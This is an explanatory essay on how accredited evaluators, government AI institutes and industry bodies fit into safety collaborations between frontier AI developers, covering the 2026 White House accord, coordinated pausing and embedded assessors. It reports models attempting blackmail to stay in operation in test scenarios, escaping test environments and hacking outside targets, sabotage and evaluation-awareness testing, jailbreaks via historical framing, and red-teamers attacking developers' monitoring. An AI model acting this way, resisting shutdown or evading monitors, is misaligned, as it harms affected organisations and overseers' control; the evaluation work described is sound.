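# The role of accredited evaluators and government agencies in AI safety collaborations

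## What safety collaborations are, and who the outside evaluators and agencies are

In a safety collaboration, two or more companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose ones) work together to reduce the risks those models pose. The companies, here called developers, may test each other's models, tell each other about accidents, or agree on conditions that a model must meet before release. Government agencies sometimes take part, as do private evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety claims.

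As of December 2026, there is no agreement on who should count as a qualified outside evaluator. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the White House that by the end of the month they would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the official text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish. The accord behind the promise does not define a qualified assessor or set rules on conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) observed in *Schellman CEO*, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assurance and would gain from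 stricter rules, but the gap is real.

### What developers do together

The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead has drawn up the most useful list of what rivals can do jointly. The version in Felstead (2026), *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, has six forms, each shown here with an example:

- Joint testing: in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's models.
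- Incident sharing: a developer whose model breaks out of its test environment tells the others how it happened, so that they can look for the same hole.
- Exchange of methods: one developer gives another the test it uses to catch a model deceiving its users.
- Pooled computing power: a large developer lends chips to a smaller one that would otherwise skip an expensive safety test.
- Common standards: the six companies in the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.
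- Agreed pauses: when one developer finds a dangerous ability in a model, its rivals also stop work on similar models until the danger is under control.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives a longer list that also includes developers jointly building models only for safety research.

Some of these place very little burden on the participants. The 2025 exercise covered only models that were already public, so its results could not have delayed a release. Felstead suggests that participants may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. Incident sharing at least has a public counterpart in companies' own disclosures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, by September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from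 a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own.

An agreed pause is far more demanding. Felstead describes a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, stops deploying similar models, and withholds the related research. The other developers are told of the failure and do the same with their similar models. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds. Every step after the initial test costs money, and the developer must also admit to its competitors that its newest model failed.

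### Why developers want agreements and outsiders distrust them

A developer that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals three months to take its customers. It might gladly accept the delay if everyone else did too, but it does not want to wait alone. Amanda Askell and colleagues, in a 2019 paper that Felstead quotes, called this a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each thinks defecting is in its own interest.

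There is some testimony that the pressure is real. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". This is one departing employee's view, but OpenAI had anticipated the problem in its own charter, which describes the danger of a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that careful developers pay for safety work, while careless ones can make the same claims for less, and customers cannot easily tell them apart. If only some companies submit to outside checks, they bear a cost that the others avoid. An agreement that covers every company removes that disadvantage.

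From outside, though, the same agreement can look like a cartel. If six companies agree to delay their models, customers get fewer products and get them later. If the companies swap details of unreleased systems, they learn each other's plans. Antitrust law treats agreements between competitors with suspicion for reasons like these. Another worry is that only the participants know what they agreed and whether they kept to it. Felstead found very few public details of how the largest existing information-sharing arrangement between developers works. In principle, an outsider with access could check that a collaboration is about safety and report publicly whether the participants are keeping to it.

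### The outsiders

Small research organisations do much of the specialised testing. METR, a non-profit, studies what models can do on their own, and has investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations, including METR and Apollo, for "embedded" work, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

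Commercial assurance firms began in older fields. Desai's firm, Schellman, became known for assessing cybersecurity. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), the company's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for instance, how often a model writes software with security holes.

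Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced models. The two most relevant here are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems that developers dealt with before releasing the models. This is direct evidence that outside testing can change what reaches the public, at least when the developer is willing to act on the results.

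The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in late 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds independent research through an AI Safety Fund and hosts the information-sharing arrangement mentioned above. Felstead describes the Forum as a third-party intermediary. It is a third party between any two of its members, but the members run it, so it is not independent of them and cannot vouch for them to anyone who doubts them.

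Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had in mind something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. It is also unclear whether this body would count as an outsider, since that depends on who appoints its board and who can overrule it.

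### Testing, auditing, certifying and accrediting

People use these terms loosely in the debate about AI, which causes a lot of confusion. The differences are easier to see in the example of an electric kettle.

A laboratory tests a kettle by boiling it dry to see whether it switches itself off before it overheats. An auditor goes to the factory, reads the records and watches the production line to find out whether the manufacturer carries out the checks it claims to. A certifier formally declares that this kind of kettle meets the safety standard, and the manufacturer can then print a mark on the box.

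The shopper still cannot tell whether the laboratory is competent. Many countries have a national accreditation body to check this, such as Britain's United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Its assessors visit the laboratory, inspect the instruments, review staff training and watch staff carry out tests. They do not evaluate the kettle itself. If satisfied, they accredit the laboratory for particular kinds of test, so accreditation for testing kettles does not cover testing drinking water.

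An AI tester might try to get a model to help break into a computer network. An auditor would examine the developer, for example by checking whether managers can overrule the safety team or whether models that only staff use have the same safeguards as public ones. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. They want audits to cover whole companies because a model can do harm even if it is never sold, and because a sound test of one component can mislead people about the whole. They also want auditors to have deep access to non-public information. In most current outside evaluations, the evaluator sends questions to the model through an ordinary interface and sees only the answers.

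AI certification exists too, though mostly further down the supply chain. Desai describes a joint offering from an American accountants' body and a company called AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a firm's security controls with a certificate for AI agents, and the technical tests are repeated every quarter. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for a programme to accredit auditors of frontier developers. Several of the group work for organisations that might apply for this accreditation.

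The White House wording does not distinguish between these activities, so a developer could keep its promise by hiring a group that only tests models or a firm that only audits procedures. If accreditation is introduced, it will be a judgement about the evaluator, not about the models it examines. An accredited evaluator can correctly report that a model is dangerous.

### Competence, independence and legitimacy

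An outsider can bring three separate things to a collaboration: competence, independence and legitimacy. Competence is the ability to do the work. Independence is the freedom to choose the questions, see the evidence and publish the findings without pressure from the company being examined. An evaluator has legitimacy when people outside the collaboration accept that it has the right and the skill to judge.

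When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, their researchers were probably as competent as anyone to do it, but they were not independent. A developer can gain by finding fault with a competitor's models, and it has a reason to be lenient if its own models will be tested next. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would have the same weakness. Desai raises a less obvious case, in which a firm helps a developer design its safety controls and later assesses them. Such a firm would be assessing its own work, although it would know the controls better than any outsider could.

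An evaluator can be independent without being competent. An accountancy firm, for example, might have no AI clients and no stake in the outcome, but also nobody on staff who has ever tested a model. Desai more or less concedes this about the assurance profession. Its members know how to examine controls and evidence, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, and neither background is enough for every part of the job. Skilled evaluators also need access to use their skills. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors may have no conflicts of interest and still lack the access they need to judge the risk.

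METR's situation shows how legitimacy can fail even when the other two appear adequate. METR has said it takes no money from frontier developers. Yet some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies, Curi reports, and critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is the spouse of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. None of this shows that the investigation was biased, but a rule about funding does not cover marriages or job moves, and both are common in a field this small.

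An evaluator or agency can also have legitimacy before it has the other qualities it needs. A legislature could give a new agency full legal authority over AI models before the agency has any engineers. To a lesser degree, the auditors the six companies hire this month will be in a similar position, with the backing of a presidential accord before anyone outside has examined their skills or business ties.

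### Four positions

People who agree that outsiders should examine frontier models disagree about who should do it. Some take a view close to the White House's, that developers should choose their own evaluators because developers understand the technology best. Others think evaluators should first have to earn accreditation from a body that can revoke it. Others want government agencies to do the testing themselves. And some think it is too early for accreditation, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and accreditation could entrench weak methods.

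Much of the disagreement is about two questions. The first is whether an evaluator can be independent of the company it examines, when that company usually pays for the work and decides what the evaluator sees. The second is whether an outsider's presence makes cooperation between competitors lawful. Anyone who doubts that a paid evaluator can be independent has a reason to prefer a government agency, even if the evaluator is accredited. The legal question matters even to people without those doubts, because an honest evaluator is little help to an agreed pause if a court decides that the pause illegally restricted output.

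## Where an outsider can sit in an agreement between rival developers

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models without an outsider. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its own models so they would not interfere with the tests. In August, they published their findings at the same time in separate reports.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. According to OpenAI (2025), the Claude models were good at following the deploying business's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They refused to answer hard factual questions up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more things up. The Claude models scored a little worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into producing forbidden content. They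 were most vulnerable when the tester rephrased a harmful request as a question about history.

In the other direction, Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to an unofficial summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning a terrorist attack. Every model from both companies would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a fictional scenario gave it a strong enough reason and an easy chance. Still, Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

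Both companies published results that were unflattering to themselves, which counts in the exercise's favour. But each company chose its own tests and wrote its own report, and no third party had both the results and the ability to publish anything the companies left out.

The tests were also poorly suited to comparing the two companies. OpenAI took some of its prompts from earlier attacks on its own models, so those prompts were more likely to work on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. Anthropic used Claude models to score many of the answers, and ran most of its tests in a text format that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. An outsider could have given all the models the same tests under the same conditions, with a grader from neither company. It could also have asked to test unreleased models. OpenAI concluded that shared testing software and more standardisation would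 make future rounds easier, and said that CAISI and UK AISI were particularly useful for this.

### Five roles for an outsider

A convener has the least power. It decides which developers and others to invite, sets the agenda and keeps the conversation away from prices and launch dates, but it cannot make anyone do anything. It hears only what each company is willing to say in front of its competitors, and it does not need to see a model.

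A clearing house learns more, because each developer tells it what went wrong and it passes the lesson to the others, if possible without naming the company. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, plays this role for its members. All of them signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum spent about a year working out the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members share: flaws in their models, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as a method of stealing or tampering with a model; and capabilities of concern, such as advanced hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.

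All six members were party to the agreement in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director testified to a US House committee. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, also asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. More than a year after signing, the members still seemed unsure how much they could safely tell each other.

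The agreement is voluntary and the channel is private, so if a developer chooses not to report that a model escaped its test environment, outsiders cannot tell that a report is missing. Frontier Model Forum's *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response* distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority within a set time. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, has introduced an incident reporting bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The department could demand reports, which the Forum cannot, but other developers would benefit only if it passed the lessons on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges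 independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents, and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst or at least review the company's investigation.

A joint tester examines several developers' models itself. Each developer gives the tester access and receives the results for its own models, and the tester may publish a comparison. The tester can choose the tests and, if it is allowed to publish, embarrass a company. But it can test only what each developer lets it see. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI tested three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 for willingness to sabotage safety research. They could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 behaved as it did.

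The tester also learns things that the public does not. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models had gone outside the permitted targets in a hacking exercise. Of the 19 such events, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved another developer's models. OpenAI published these numbers without naming the other developer, whose identity UK AISI knew.

If the developers have agreed to act on test results, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold they set beforehand. The judge needs the same evidence as the tester. The judge can answer with just a yes or no, so competitors learn very little, but a yes can halt a product worth billions of dollars. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants shared thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would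 enforce.

Finally, an outsider can maintain the common standard. It decides which tests count, how many attempts a tester should make and what score is too dangerous. It needs general lessons from many tests but little secret information about particular models, and it shares the standard with every developer. Its power is indirect but considerable, since a small change in the passing score can stop a model it has never seen. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors design their studies differently because technical standards are lacking, which makes the results hard to compare.

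The standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis would combine several of these roles. Under his July 2026 plan, the industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding. At that point one organisation would write the threshold, run the test and give the verdict. This would be quick, but a badly chosen threshold might last a long time because nobody else would be in a position to notice it.

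### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) shows what the judge's role could involve. Its five steps are a test for dangerous capabilities, a pause by the developer whose model fails, a matching pause by its rivals, a period of analysis and precautions, and a return to work once the models are safe enough.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what makes a developer stop. Antitrust law may not treat them all alike.

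In voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and public pressure is the only enforcement. This approach had a partial trial in the summer of 2026, when the frontier companies signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier, after a run of hacking incidents involving their models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped.

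In a pausing agreement, the developers promise each other to pause under stated conditions. This is firmer, but it relies on each company to report its own failures to its competitors, and the company that has just built the most capable model has the strongest reason not to report them.

A mutual auditor removes some of that temptation because developers no longer judge their own models. One evaluator tests every participant's models, and all participants agree to pause if any model fails. A developer can still try to hide a model from the auditor.

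In the last version, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. Unlike the other versions, this one can bind a company that would never have signed an agreement.

The mutual auditor would know a great deal that the developers do not learn about each other. If an unreleased model at developer A failed a test for helping to make a pathogen, the auditor would know that the model was A's, how capable it was, how the testers drew out the dangerous ability and when A had planned to release it. It would also know whether A's rivals, B and C, were developing something similar. B and C would need to hear only that a model had failed, what sort of ability it had and which work they must stop. A would not need to learn how close behind B and C were.

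METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer it belongs to, and they discuss it using codenames.

This secrecy is limited in a group of three. B knows that the failed model is not its own, so it must belong to A or C, and a sudden delay at A would reveal that it was A's. The pausing scheme also creates a problem that METR's rules do not solve. Somebody must decide which models at B and C are similar enough to A's to be paused, and that person has to compare the secrets of all three companies. Leaked information from that comparison would be very valuable to any of them.

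### False alarms and missed dangers

The 2025 exercise produced a false alarm, though nothing depended on it. OpenAI used an automatic grader, a program that scores how harmful each answer is. In one test prompt, a landlord who despised babies, elderly people and people with disabilities asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Claude Sonnet 4 refused outright, which the grader scored as a success. Claude Opus 4 told the landlord to use only lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and to apply them equally to everyone. The grader scored this as a failure. After reviewing many such errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that they explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that test. If both companies had agreed to stop work whenever a model fell below a certain score, such mistakes could have stopped them both.

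Suppose, for illustration, that the members of a pausing agreement run twenty evaluations in a year, and that all the models are harmless. Each evaluation has a 2% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others. The chance of no false alarms in all twenty is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause is about 33%.

The result changes quickly with the error rate:

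| Chance of a false alarm in each evaluation | Chance of at least one needless pause in twenty evaluations |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

To keep the yearly risk down to 5%, the evaluator could afford a false alarm in only about one evaluation in 390.

Suppose the twenty evaluations are split evenly among five developers. If a verdict binds only the developer whose model failed, each developer has a 1 − 0.98^4 chance of a needless pause in a year, or about 8%. Under the joint agreement, every developer is exposed to all twenty evaluations, which raises its risk to 33%. Each mistake also does more damage, because all five companies stop and their customers cannot switch to a competitor. To bring each developer's risk back down to 8%, the evaluator would have to cut its error rate from 2% to about 0.4%, so an evaluator accurate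 enough to advise one company may not be accurate enough to issue verdicts that bind all five.

In practice the errors would not be fully independent. If a mutual auditor uses the same faulty grader on every model, its false alarms will tend to occur together. The average would still be 0.4 false alarms a year, but more years would have none and an occasional year would have several.

An evaluator can also pass a dangerous model. Its testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out the dangerous ability, or the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Souly and colleagues also examined whether models can tell an evaluation from real use. A mutual auditor could make such misses worse, because one auditor using one method may overlook the same ability at all five companies. Five evaluators with different methods are unlikely all to overlook it, and under Alaga and Schuett's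 scheme a single detection is enough to warn everyone.

Reducing the risk of a needless pause usually means missing more dangerous models, and vice versa. Suppose two tests with independent errors each catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If the developers agree to pause only when a model fails both tests, the chance of a needless pause in twenty evaluations of harmless models falls from 33% with one test to under 1%, but the share of dangerous models missed rises from 10% to 19%. If they pause when a model fails either test, only 1% of dangerous models are missed, but the chance of a needless pause rises to 55%.

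Some false alarms are worth accepting, because a needless month's pause costs a lot of money, whereas a missed model that helps somebody make a pathogen could kill a great many people. But developers can leave a voluntary agreement if there are too many false alarms, and it won't catch any dangerous models if they all leave. Most alarms will be false if dangerous models are rare. If one model in 200 is dangerous, for example, about four in five alarms from the single test above will be false, even though the test wrongly flags only 2% of harmless models.

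A two-stage response would help. After a failed test, all the companies could pause for a few days while a different team repeats it, and only a confirmed failure would lead to a long pause. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors who repeat tests mostly choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They often find mistakes in how the original testers ran or scored the test. The second team might still wrongly clear a dangerous model, but a disagreement between the teams would at least be a reason to look harder before work resumed.

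### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The closest real example of a mutual auditor is METR's work on its first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026. METR studied the strongest in-house models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four companies gave it non-public information, such as how their own staff used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorized operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

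METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the findings, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter secureainow, also reports that the companies had no right to approve the final text. These are fairly strong terms for an outsider, but a company may still be able to keep the evidence for a conclusion private, and readers then have to take METR's word for it.

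METR also acted partly as a clearing house, gathering incidents in which AI agents had deceived people or overstepped their instructions, some of them reported privately by the companies. Its access varied by company. Anthropic was the only one where a METR researcher spent weeks working on the inside, as an early kind of embedded assessor, trying to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

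Most risk assessments cover one model when it goes on sale. METR examined whole companies, and argues that doing this periodically is a much more promising way to assess the risk from misaligned models. An agreement to pause would benefit from this approach but would require faster results. METR's report covered February and March and came out in May, by which time a developer could have trained and released another model.

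The project had no threshold and no agreed pause, so METR's conclusions did not oblige anyone to stop. Participation was also voluntary. METR lists Amazon among the partners in its pilot assessments, but Amazon was not one of the four companies in the May report. SpaceX and Nvidia, which have since signed the White House accord, were not in the report either. If METR had found something alarming and all four companies had agreed to pause, Amazon, SpaceX and Nvidia could have carried on.

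## The view that developers should choose their own evaluators

METR could study four rival developers in early 2026 only because all four agreed to give it access. Some people think outside evaluation should continue to work this way, with a developer choosing an evaluator, the two negotiating what the evaluator may see and publish, and either free to withdraw. This is close to official American policy, because the White House accord leaves each company to find its own auditor.

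### Why developers want to choose

The companies that signed the accord wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the long extracts in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). On this view, the auditor's job is to help the company meet that responsibility. A developer also has a commercial reason to hire a good auditor. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "Safety is how trust is earned" at the signing described in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A hospital deciding whether to give AI agents access to its records will not be reassured by an auditor nobody respects, so a developer that wants the hospital's business should pick an auditor the hospital trusts. The commercial argument is much weaker for harms to people who aren't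 customers. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer.

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. The six companies signed the accord on 29 September and promised to hire auditors by 31 December, whereas an accreditation scheme would need written criteria and trained assessors before the first accredited evaluator could start. A developer can also bring in an evaluator it knows before a model is released. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and could read the model's reasoning, but it ran only a few tests of its own in that time (METR, 2026). The review was quick partly because METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, which it took on trust, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

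Confidentiality is probably the developers' most serious concern. When Anthropic removed material from a METR report in November 2026, it said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This clearly serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but there is also a safety argument. If a company discovers how to make AI research much faster, publishing the method would speed up every developer, including the least careful. Attackers also target evaluators. METR has disclosed two security incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer that chooses its evaluator can inspect the evaluator's security first and refuse if it is poor.

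Trust between developers and evaluators also seems to have grown with practice. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of a written report, with and without redactions. In March 2026 it let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanked all four companies for "more editorial independence than in previous external evaluation engagements". The practice spread to a second developer in October, when one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found new weaknesses. Nobody had required any of this. It is the best evidence for the voluntary approach, although most of it concerns one unusually trusted evaluator and one developer.

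Finally, nobody yet knows the best way to examine a frontier developer. In just over a year, METR tried tests before release, reviews of companies' written arguments, attacks on monitoring systems and a joint study of four companies. A regulator that had fixed a procedure in early 2025 might well have chosen to test each model before release, but METR now thinks periodic examination of the whole company is more promising. The Frontier Model Forum has observed that assessors lack shared technical standards. This makes it hard to require evaluators to follow one, but a standard may take longer to appear if every developer negotiates its own kind of examination.

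### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The document, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has about a page of text and a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

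Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
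4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer requires the auditor to assess only the company's controls, not how dangerous its models are. Suppose a developer installs a program designed to catch four in five attempts by AI agents to leave their test environment. An auditor who confirms that it does so can truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though one attempt in five still succeeds. The White House's December statement describes the auditor's job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety", so the companies could reasonably disagree about what they have promised to buy.

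The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, and agreed the deadlines that Stan set out:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
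| A public plan, with dates, for building technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards that the controls must meet | End of January 2027 |
| If possible, a first check on compliance by independent board members | End of January 2027 |

The White House's list in December had SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September one had xAI.

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor would check, which is a little odd. An early start could be useful if the auditor points out what the standards ought to cover, but the auditor would then be close to checking its own work. The companies also set no date for an audit to finish, so the board committee may have nothing from the auditor to read at its first meeting. In the wording that The Jerusalem Post quoted, the companies only "will aim" to hold that meeting.

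The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. A developer could hire a firm that owns its shares, sells it other services or helped design the controls, and still argue that it had kept its promise.

It also requires little of a company whose auditor finds a problem. The company must fix the problem and the board committee must see that it does, but none of the four layers obliges the company to delay a release, tell the government or publish the finding. If an auditor reported in February that a monitoring system missed most escapes, the board could accept a plan to repair it by August. The company could keep using its models in the meantime and would arguably have kept its word, and people outside the company may never learn what the auditor found. This fits badly with the accord's stated aim of giving the public confidence, which Zuckerberg also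 stressed at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Desai, whose firm sells accredited assurance, is the most prominent critic of these gaps. Still, much of what she asks for would cost very little. Assessors would disclose their business ties to the developer before starting, and their reports would state what they had left out. She is right to worry about scope, because a developer can ask an honest evaluator a narrow question, get a favourable answer, and leave customers thinking that the whole system passed.

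Supporters of the accord disagree about its purpose. Amodei called it only "a start", and the text allows that its steps may later become law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility". Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", though no court will enforce it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer might have helped, since a board committee would have heard from the people running the controls. But the report also shows how easily a company can overrule its own staff.

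In Paris on 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed another voluntary promise, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories said that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it, according to The Next Web. Its promise on outside testing is weaker than the accord's, because "where appropriate" lets a company decide that a test is not appropriate.

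### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the accord's signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have gone well beyond it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI described its November agreements with four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The partners are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI systems).

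| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Embedded in the company, within limits |
| Scope | METR's first large study covered how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
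| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | Not among the powers that Anthropic announced | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Who can end it | Presumably either side, as the arrangement is voluntary | Presumably either side, as the arrangement is voluntary |

Anthropic's approach allows deeper investigation, because six people with an employee's access can pursue any question, including ones nobody anticipated when they signed the contract. OpenAI's approach is broader, and four organisations with different skills are less likely to share a blind spot. But if each has an agreed scope, nobody may be responsible for a problem that falls between two scopes. Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI had stopped short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised is important for this reason.

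Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. METR's staff lack this protection. Anthropic also gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so it has decided which outsider will be best placed to criticise it. It chose a demanding evaluator, but a less scrupulous developer could use the same freedom to choose a friendly one.

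METR now works inside both companies. If it finds a weakness in one company's monitoring, it will know to look for the same weakness in the other's, which a separate evaluator at each company could not easily do. But what outsiders know about two of the leading developers now depends heavily on one organisation's judgement.

### What METR's reviews of Anthropic have found

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, and its reviews are the best available evidence of what an evaluator will say about the developer that chose it.

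Anthropic's February 2026 report considered the risk that a model could take over the work of scientists and speed up progress faster than people could manage. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most tests meant to measure this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

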